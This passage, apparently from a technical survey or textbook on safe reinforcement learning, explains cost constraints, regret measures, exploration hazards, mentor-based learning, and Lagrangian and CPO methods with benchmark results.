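*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* has no formal guarantee of meeting its own cost limit, and proposes a training method that has a high probability of producing a model that meets the limit. The limit applies to the model's average cost, so a model that meets it can still give some unsafe responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

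### When careful episodes cancel out harmful ones

Each of these requirements describes a single policy, but an agent goes through many policies as it trains. Xu and colleagues distinguish between applying the limit only to the final policy and to every policy from π₁ to π_K. A weaker option is to apply it to the run as a whole, which lets careful episodes make up for harmful ones, an effect researchers call error cancellation.

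Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 50 and one with an expected cost of 0. There are two ways to add up its violations:

Net violation = (J_C(π₁) − d) + … + (J_C(π_K) − d)

Violation without cancellation = max(0, J_C(π₁) − d) + … + max(0, J_C(π_K) − d)

If an agent alternates between exceeding the limit by 25 in one episode and staying 25 below it in the next, its net violation after 1,000 episodes is 0, because the amounts above and below the limit cancel. Without cancellation, the violation is 12,500, since the agent broke the limit by 25 in 500 episodes.

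Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the net sum weak regret and the other strong regret. They found that existing proofs for primal-dual algorithms, the family behind most modern methods for constrained tasks, bounded only weak regret. These algorithms raise the penalty for harm when the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below, so they can oscillate indefinitely. The proofs did give a guarantee for one kind of final policy, which picks one of the training policies at random. In the alternating run, this policy's expected cost is 25, but half the time it picks the policy that costs 50.

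Müller and colleagues designed the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes K. Their bound is proportional to K^0.93, up to logarithmic factors, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed margin shrinks towards zero. Reducing the bound on that share to a tenth of its value would take about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had presented an algorithm with a much better bound, proportional to √K, but it needed more computation.

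The 2024 algorithm did better than its bound in a simulation of a randomly generated task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. With settings chosen by experiment, its oscillations faded, while the older primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit. The older algorithm still had lower weak regret. The proof covers tasks small enough to fit in a table. It guarantees approximate safety in most episodes, not all, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't recognise an unsafe action before trying it.

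Strong regret still allows a policy's low-cost episodes to offset its high-cost ones, because it uses the policy's expected cost. An agent that follows the policy that produced the disaster log throughout training has an expected cost of 25 in every episode. Its strong regret is therefore 0, even though it causes a disaster about once in 100 episodes.

### How long a violation lasts

It can also matter whether the unsafe steps in an episode are consecutive. A motor may survive overheating for eight separate steps but burn out if it overheats for eight in a row. Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), to capture this difference during training.

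To calculate EMCC, they divide training into thirds and look at the batches of episodes that the agent collects between updates. For each episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. The highest result in a batch is that batch's score, and EMCC is the average score over all batches in the chosen third. They can also average only the highest-scoring batches, such as the top 10 per cent. In one illustration, two episodes have similar total costs, but their longest unsafe runs are 8 steps and 3 steps. In episodes of 50 steps, the maximum in Circle2D, these runs would score 0.16 and 0.06.

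On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of the cost, had the same cost rate over training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's longest violations lasted much longer. But CPO's final policy was more harmful, with an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit of 5, compared with 0.01 for WCSAC's. These figures are averages of three training runs. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, which makes a high EMCC more likely for CPO, so batch size doesn't explain CPO's lower EMCC.

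An agent can have a low EMCC without exploring carefully. On the same level, a version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty scored 0.19 in the last third of training because it had settled on a direct route through the forbidden zone and crossed it quickly, at a cost of 9 in every episode. EMCC also rates long violations as worse than short ones, which is reasonable for overheating or speeding but not for hitting a person. A fatal collision lasting one step of a 50-step episode scores only 0.02.

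Dividing the cost by the episode's length helps when episodes can end early. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, the penalised TRPO had a lower cost per episode early in training than an algorithm called SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter, and its EMCC was higher (0.85 compared with 0.76). A fall that ends the episode keeps the recorded cost down, and adds nothing to it unless the designer has given falling a cost.

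### Who writes the cost function

All of these measures start from the cost of each step, and somebody has to decide what that cost includes. For a robot, the designer usually decides, and might set a cost of 1 for touching a shelf. For a language model, people label examples and a second network, called a cost model, learns from them. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the procedure used in *Safe RLHF*. Labellers mark each response as safe or unsafe and choose the safer of two responses. The cost model learns to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The cost it gives a new response depends on what the labellers noticed and how well the model generalises from their labels.

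If the designer leaves a harm out of the cost function, its cost is 0. Suppose the warehouse robot's cost function counts collisions but not blocked fire exits. A robot that parks in front of an exit all day then meets every requirement in this section, whether the limit applies to the average, the worst cases or each step. Changing the requirement won't help, because every requirement uses the same costs.

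A cost limit can make a harm that the cost function omits more likely. If the cost function counts collisions but not blocking a fire exit, a robot in a crowded aisle has a reason to wait in the empty space by the exit. The plain PPO and TRPO agents in the Safety Gym experiments had no information about hazards, and an agent is in the same position with any harm that its cost function omits.

Xu and colleagues note that a precise description of the risks is often unavailable beforehand, and give this as a reason to manage risk both during and after training. Some requirements are also hard to express as a cost per step. Wachi and colleagues mention work that requires the agent to be able to return to a safe starting state, and work that states constraints in formal logic or ordinary language.

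If someone discovers after training that the cost function omitted a harm, the developer can add it and recount the violations in the old episodes, provided the log contains the robot's positions and actions. A log of the costs alone isn't enough, because those costs were calculated without the omitted harm.

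## Why trial and error does harm, and what must be known beforehand to avoid it

Even a complete cost function doesn't keep an agent from doing harm while it learns, because the agent usually finds out whether an action is harmful by taking it. Neural networks add errors, which better algorithms can partly fix. But no algorithm can distinguish a harmless untried action from a fatal one without information about the environment. To avoid irreversible errors, the agent must start with some knowledge or be able to ask someone who has it.

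### Misjudged danger and forgotten accidents

Exploration causes some accidents even when the agent's estimates are good, as when random moves sent the Q-learning agent over the cliff. Other accidents happen because the estimates are wrong. A network gives an estimate for every situation, including those the agent has never met, and this estimate can be far too low or far too high.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found value estimates that were too low when they trained agents on four versions of the island test. One agent had no information about its distance to the water, and its early falls led its network to give low values to safe and risky cells alike. The agent stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out. Another agent, which received the distance, learned which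 cells were risky and found the best policy.

Estimates that are too high are more dangerous. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position runs from 0 to 1, and each move shifts it left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A simple safe policy is to move left above some height and right below it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, quickly learned to avoid the edge. With further training, its policy degraded to always moving right, and the player fell again.

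Lipton and colleagues attribute such relapses to forgetting. A DQN usually learns from a replay buffer, a store of recent steps. While the buffer contains falls, the updates keep the value estimates near the edge low. Once the agent stops falling, newer steps replace the falls, and the updates no longer keep those estimates low. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second would fill a buffer of a million steps in about 28 hours. If it hit nothing in that time, the buffer would contain no collisions. A larger penalty for collisions wouldn't help, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the collision. Keeping every step doesn't solve the problem either, since accidents then make up an ever smaller share of the data.

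Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates F(s), the probability that an accident will follow within a set number of steps from state s. It learns from a separate store of states that came shortly before accidents, which the agent never empties. Half of its training examples come from this store and half from safe states. The main network then learns from a reduced target:

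Intrinsic-fear target = Q-learning target − λ × F(s′)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ordinary DQN kept failing at a constant rate, and the agents with intrinsic fear did far better. A fear network that predicted failure only five steps ahead detected the danger too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the range to 20 steps.

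Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying accidents more often, without the second network, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN, so a shortage of accidents in the data may not be the whole explanation. In the video game Asteroids, intrinsic fear reduced the number of lives lost, while in Seaquest the agent scored more points but lost lives at a similar rate.

*Trial without Error* offers more direct evidence of forgetting. In this 2017 paper, a blocking system stopped a Pong-playing agent from carrying out catastrophic actions, but the agent kept attempting them after it had mastered the game. The probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Always choosing the top-rated action didn't reduce the attempts, so random choice wasn't the cause. Only setting the learning rate to zero, which stops all updates, reduced them.

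Freezing the network at the end of training therefore prevents further forgetting, but it doesn't restore what the network has already forgotten. If a developer froze the Pong agent when the probability was 0.3, the final policy would be far more dangerous than a version from shortly before or after. Developers need to evaluate the exact version they intend to release, since good behaviour earlier in training is weak evidence of how that version will behave.

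### Why an agent without prior knowledge makes fatal errors

Intrinsic fear can't prevent the first accidents, because the fear network learns from them. Methods with a cost limit have the same problem. When Mani and colleagues used constrained policy optimisation to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, the hand dropped the pen about 6,700 times. They write that a deep reinforcement learning agent without prior information will probably violate its constraints while exploring.

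*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. If the agent takes the first action with probability q, it ends up in Hell with probability q when the first action leads there and 1 − q when the second does. At least one of these probabilities is 50 per cent or more, so no algorithm can do well in both cases.

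An agent that could stand still would avoid Hell but give up Heaven. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent has to try every action that might turn out to be the best. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this holds for asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. This standard of optimality is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from inside the trap.

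Suppose a robot has pressed an unlabelled switch 100 times and gained nothing. Everything it has observed is still consistent with an environment in which the 101st press brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never pressed the switch again, it would fail to become optimal in that environment. A robot guaranteed to become optimal in every possible environment must therefore press again, and the same reasoning applies after every later press. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

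Now suppose that one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving m separate tries is at most

(1 − ε)^m

For ε = 0.001, this probability falls below 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 tries, and it approaches zero with more tries. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point where it no longer has recurring opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to become unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

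An agent can escape this result by giving up the guarantee. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and accepted that he might be missing out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, can also decide to forgo a possible reward. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that it always will, and another try is no longer worth losing the 0.5.

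The theorem shows that a designer who wants to rule out fatal errors must either let the agent leave some promising actions untried or give it a way to judge them without trying them. It doesn't show that deep reinforcement learning agents will destroy themselves, because they aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment and their training ends after a finite number of steps.

### Staying able to return

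Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can reverse any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this assumption is false for most physical systems. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to where it took off.

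They proposed making the ability to return a requirement. The agent explores with an outbound policy until a recall at some time T, then switches to a return policy. An outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. With δ = 0.99, for instance, a helicopter learning to fly must have a 99 per cent chance of landing safely whenever the experiment ends.

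The agent also has to know which route leads home. Suppose a robot can go through a one-way door into a room with two exits. One exit leads home and the other into a pit, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The robot has only a 50 per cent chance of taking the route home, so the existence of a route isn't enough. Labelling individual states as safe or unsafe isn't enough either. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, and their safety depends on what they do afterwards.

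Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their method instead calculates a lower bound on the chance of getting home. It replaces the many possible environments with an average one and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. It then finds the best return policy, followed by the best exploration policy whose lower bound is at least δ. The method may reject safe policies, but it handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

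Whether returning home means that no harm was done depends on what the state includes. If it includes only the robot's position, a robot that runs somebody over and drives back to its dock counts as having returned home. But if it includes everything in the warehouse, even opening a parcel is irreversible. The designer therefore has to decide which changes matter, much as they would when writing a cost function.

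### Inferring danger from similar situations

To apply this method, the agent needs some idea of what an action does before taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let what the agent learns about one place change its uncertainty about others. They call it "critical for safety" to learn about states and actions before visiting them.

The simplest way to avoid harm while exploring is to assume that danger changes gradually. Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 25 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures a slope of 10 degrees where it stands, all ground within 3 metres is safe. It can drive to the edge of that area, measure again and extend the safe area from there.

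Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, make the same idea work with noisy measurements. They give an estimate and a margin of error for each unvisited place, and the margin is smaller near places the agent has measured. The agent starts in an area the designer knows is safe and moves only to places that would be safe even at the pessimistic end of the margin. Each measurement narrows the margins nearby, so the area open to the agent grows.

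Such an agent can explore without violations if the safe starting area and the assumption about gradual change are correct. A crevasse in otherwise gentle ground would break that assumption, and the rover could drive into it after calculating a high probability of safety. The agent also can't cross a dangerous strip to reach safe ground on the other side, so it may never find the best policy. Choosing what to measure is just as important. In Adventure Seeker, the reward rises steadily up to the edge, so an agent that judged safety by nearby rewards would walk off the hill.

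### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the task can show the agent what to do without the agent having to try anything dangerous. But a person can't supervise every step forever. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often.

At each step, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(t) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe is the product μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T). The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The product covers every step the agent takes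 while learning, so regret that approaches zero is a guarantee of safety during training.

Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. If the mentor recommended an action for input x′, taking it at input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. They call this local generalisation. On its own, it isn't enough. Their first theorem states that if the share of steps with a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

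The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the answer for one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the rest, it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each error has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

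The second theorem adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that don't cluster too heavily in any one region. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour the class allows. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and shifts weight away from those that contradict the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, which keeps errors rare. It also asks whenever its proposed action is one that the mentor hasn't recommended for any sufficiently similar input, which limits the harm from each error. Together, these rules make both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero.

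The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward in an environment with irreversible errors and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap pays for it on every later step. For states described by n numbers, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

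T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

If we ignore constant factors, the agent must ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1, but about 530,000 when n = 10. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, it would ask at nearly every step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no existing method can do. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

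Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than its mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is still not guaranteed to be safe, because it can misjudge a situation and walk into a trap while acting on its own.

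### Starting from a safe policy

Instead of a mentor, the designer can give the agent a policy that is already safe, such as a slow, rule-based controller for a car. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent can improve on this policy without ever exceeding its cost limit. The paper's algorithms handle several rewards at once, and the guarantee covers both the policies used in training and the final one.

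The starting policy has to be strictly safe, which means that its expected cost γ is below the limit d. Before each episode, the algorithm works out a pessimistic estimate U of what a new candidate policy might cost. If U is above the limit, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

ψ = (U − d) / (U − γ)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost of this random choice is then at most d. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 5 and an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of up to 1. In the first episode, the algorithm knows nothing about the candidate, so U is 1,000 and ψ is about 0.98. The agent follows the safe policy 98 per cent of the time, but in the other 2 per cent it acts completely at random for the whole episode, which could cost as much as 1,000. The result counts this as zero violation because the limit applies to the average over both possibilities.

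Li and colleagues also cover the case where a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one. The agent starts with an estimation phase, in which it may break the limit. This phase ends once the average cost of the policies tried so far is clearly below the limit. A random choice among those policies then serves as the safe policy, even though some may have exceeded the limit individually. With high probability, the total violation during the estimation phase stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, and no violations occur afterwards.

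The bound can still be large. For a task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the best achievable margin below the limit is 1, the theorem requires a run on the order of 78,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple this number. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its costs, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every episode starts afresh regardless of the previous one. The last assumption fails for a robot that wrecks itself during the estimation phase, because it cannot start another episode. The designer also cannot set the limit to zero, because costs are never negative and no policy could then be strictly below the limit.

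## Learning under a limit on cost

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers only tasks small enough to represent in a table, and deep reinforcement learning agents usually face far larger ones. Most of these agents learn with a Lagrangian method, a primal-dual algorithm that adjusts the penalty for harm until the expected cost settles at the limit. The final policy may stay within the limit even though many earlier policies exceeded it. Other methods are designed to keep every policy in training within the limit, but they need more data or more knowledge at the start.

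### A penalty that changes during training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of setting the fine, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

The fine is called the multiplier, λ. With J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy, J_C(π) for its expected cost and d for the limit, the method uses the function

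L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

It looks for the policy with the largest L when a nonnegative λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If a policy's cost is more than d, a large enough λ makes L as low as we like, so that policy can't be the answer. If its cost is less than d, λ = 0 gives the smallest L, which is just the return. The answer is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the limit.

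In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It runs the current policy π_k for a batch of episodes, measures the cost and changes the multiplier:

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + α × (J_C(π_k) − d))

Here α is a step size. The algorithm then changes the policy to increase J_R − λ × J_C, and runs the new policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a limit of 25 bumps per episode, and that driving faster brings more reward but causes more bumps. At a speed that causes x bumps per episode, its expected return is 2x − x²/100. With a penalty of λ per bump, the best choice is x = 100 − 50λ, which is 100 bumps with no penalty and 25 with λ = 1.5. The robot starts slowly, with 10 bumps per episode and λ = 0. Let α be 0.01, and let each policy update move x halfway to the best value for the current λ.

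| Round | Bumps per episode | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 66 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 54 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 41 | 1.61 |
| 7 | 30 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 21 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.55 |
| 11 | 21 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 23 | 1.49 |

The first policy is within the limit only because the robot hasn't yet learned to drive fast. Once it has, the cost rises sharply, and the multiplier takes several rounds to grow large enough to bring it back down. If training stops after round 12, the final policy is within the limit, but six of the twelve policies exceeded it and the run averaged 36 bumps per episode.

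Different numbers would not remove the overshoot. From round 2 on, the multiplier is α times the net excess, which is the running total of the amounts above the limit minus the amounts below it. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 1.5 takes a net excess of 1.5 / 0.01 = 150. If each round has 30 episodes, that means 4,500 bumps beyond what the limit allows. A larger α would reduce this total but make the multiplier swing more widely.

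The designer can start with a high multiplier instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested a starting value of 1,000 on two simple tasks. The agent stayed within the limit but sometimes earned much less reward. The paper warns that a high start may only postpone the problem, because the agent can learn a new skill after the multiplier has come down. In one of its tasks, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

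Researchers have borrowed from control engineering to make the multiplier respond faster. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares three update rules on simulated driving tasks. On the CarButton task, the agent was over its limit for 90 per cent of training with the classical rule. A PID controller, which also takes account of how fast the cost is changing, reduced this to 85 per cent, and the new ADRC rule reduced it to 50 per cent. Average cost fell from 84 to 34.

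*CSPO* (2026) changes the policy update instead. It adds a correction that pushes the policy back towards the limit by roughly the shortest route. The correction is zero while the policy is within the limit, so it shortens violations without preventing them. The paper proves that the correction does not change the candidate solutions of the original problem, but this proof covers only where training can end, not what happens during training.

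The same is true of Lagrangian methods in general. Achiam and colleagues write that only the policy at convergence is guaranteed to meet the constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing these methods with a hard safety filter.

### When the final policy breaks the limit too

Training often ends before the policy and the multiplier have settled, and sometimes they can't settle. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to heat a building with little energy while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. The limit on violations was zero, but an episode could begin with the building already too cold or too warm, so every policy had some violation. The multiplier therefore rose to its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs. The final policies still broke the limit, and they used more energy than agents trained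 with a modest fixed penalty. A limit above zero would have let the multiplier settle, but it would have changed the requirement by allowing some discomfort.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a less predictable failure when it trained a Lagrangian version of DQN on three control tasks. On a simulated quadrotor, the final policy broke the safety condition on 59 per cent of checks, compared with 35 per cent for the best version saved during training. On a pendulum task, the average was 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 49, so some runs ended far more safely than others. A designer who uses a Lagrangian method therefore still has to measure the cost of the final policy.

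### Checking each update beforehand

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to avoid the overshoot by predicting the cost of a new policy before the agent runs it. The prediction has to come from episodes the agent collected with the old policy. It is less reliable the more the two policies differ, because the new one may lead to states the old one seldom visited.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on this error:

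J_C(new) ≤ J_C(old) + predicted change + error term

The error term grows with the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. If the first policy is within the limit and every update keeps the whole right-hand side at or below d, every policy in training stays within the limit. But at common discount factors the error term is so large that the updates would have to be tiny.

CPO therefore drops the error term and restricts the size of the step. It considers only policies whose average difference from the old one, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, is at most δ. Among those with a predicted cost within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. This leaves a weaker guarantee:

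J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the new policy may exceed the limit by up to 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100, so the formula guarantees nothing in this case.

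The practical algorithm also approximates the cost as a linear function of the network's weights near the current policy, and estimates the slope from a sample of episodes. It then shrinks the proposed step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If the policy is so far over the limit that no allowed step would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost. Achiam and colleagues included this recovery step because they expected approximation errors to produce some unsafe policies. As a margin of safety, they also increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

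In their tests, simulated robots ran in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. Dulac-Arnold et al. and *DEPLOY-RL* gave opposite impressions of CPO, and each is partly right. The algorithm is meant to keep training safe, but the practical version may exceed the limit during training.

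### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder tasks in Safety Gym, where a robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point-like vehicle, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged machine called Doggo. It moves among hazards (circles on the ground that it should not enter), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each of the nine pairings of robot and task has two difficulty levels with costs, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise one safe route.

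Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost. The cost limit was 25 per episode, or a cost rate of 0.025 per step. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues reported the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate over all of training. They ranked any agent that met the limit above any agent that broke it, regardless of return.

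The table gives their averages over the 18 environments as percentages of the result for plain PPO.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109 | 113 | 100 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 33 | 1.8 | 26.5 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit by the end of training, but CPO failed to meet it in almost every environment, contradicting the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to its approximation errors, which probably mattered more in these harder tasks. They also left out the learned estimate of future danger that Achiam and colleagues used, so CPO ran without part of its safety margin.

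A low cost didn't always mean the agent had learned to do the task safely. With the Doggo robot, Lagrangian PPO's final return was 0 per cent of plain PPO's, and Lagrangian TRPO's was about 5 per cent. Plain PPO had learned to walk, so the robot was capable of the task. The penalties seem to have kept the Lagrangian agents from learning to walk at all.

The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and lets users add new algorithms and tasks. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate sets of measures for training and testing.

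### Remembering where the danger is

Ray and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm that learns only from its latest episodes, and has no model of its environment, must keep encountering danger to keep learning about it, however the multiplier is tuned. They suggested that agents should either remember old experience or learn a model.

Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how many steps separate the current state from an unsafe one. This network learns from the agent's earlier policies as well as the current one, and its estimate becomes an extra input to the policy. If a car is in the wrong lane, for example, the estimate would indicate that an unsafe state is probably a few steps away, whichever policy had led the car there.

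In the pen-turning task described earlier, this addition reduced CPO's drops during training from about 6,700 to 4,800 and raised its return by more than 70 per cent. In a driving simulator, total cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997. On the Safety Gym task PointGoal1, the return nearly doubled, but the cost rate fell only from 0.0161 to 0.0149. The cost limit of 10 per episode corresponds to a rate of 0.010 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so the agent still exceeded the limit on average.

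The method assumes no prior knowledge and doesn't guarantee safety during training or in the final policy. Like intrinsic fear, it can't prevent the first accidents, although a network trained on one Safety Gym task helped the agent meet the limit sooner on another. It also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The track's entrance would look safe because the unsafe state is too many steps away.

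### Collecting enough data for a safe update

CPO's estimates come from a sample, and a small sample can make an unsafe update look safe. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many episodes an agent needs to guard against this. Like CPO, their algorithm, RL-SGF, limits each update using estimates of the cost and its slope, but it adds a term for how sharply the cost could curve. With enough episodes per update, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

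This guarantee covers one update at a time. To be 95 per cent sure that 1,500 updates in a row are safe, the designer would need a δ of about 1 in 60,000. The required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so lowering δ from 0.05 to this value takes less than four times as many episodes.

Mestres and colleagues tested the algorithm on two robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. The first robot could move in any direction and started with a policy that steered away from obstacles. The second had to steer like a vehicle and started with random weights, which usually made its initial policy unsafe. The table shows the percentage of policies during training that met the limit, including results for the Lagrangian method with two starting values λ₀.

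| Robot | Lagrangian, λ₀ = 0 | Lagrangian, λ₀ = 4 | CPO | RL-SGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | 26.7 | 85.4 | 99.88 | 99.96 |
| Steers like a vehicle | 2.2 | 83.3 | 99.72 | 99.83 |

In a further test, less than 0.4 per cent of RL-SGF's policies broke the limit when it used 10 episodes per update, and none did when it used 400. Over 1,500 updates, these settings require 15,000 and 600,000 episodes respectively. On a real robot, the extra episodes add wear and risk, since a policy within the limit can still cause some harm.

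The limit in these tests was also loose. The paper's formula guarantees that a policy that meets the limit avoids all obstacles with a probability of at least 1 − βT, where β is a setting and T is the number of steps. This minimum is 50 per cent for the first robot. For the second it is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing for that robot. The actual policies may well have done better, but "99.96 per cent safe" doesn't mean that 99.96 per cent of trips were free of collisions.

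### A barrier at the limit

Interior-point methods keep the policy away from the limit by making the objective fall steeply as it comes near. The most common version uses a logarithm:

maximise J_R(π) + η × log(d − J_C(π))

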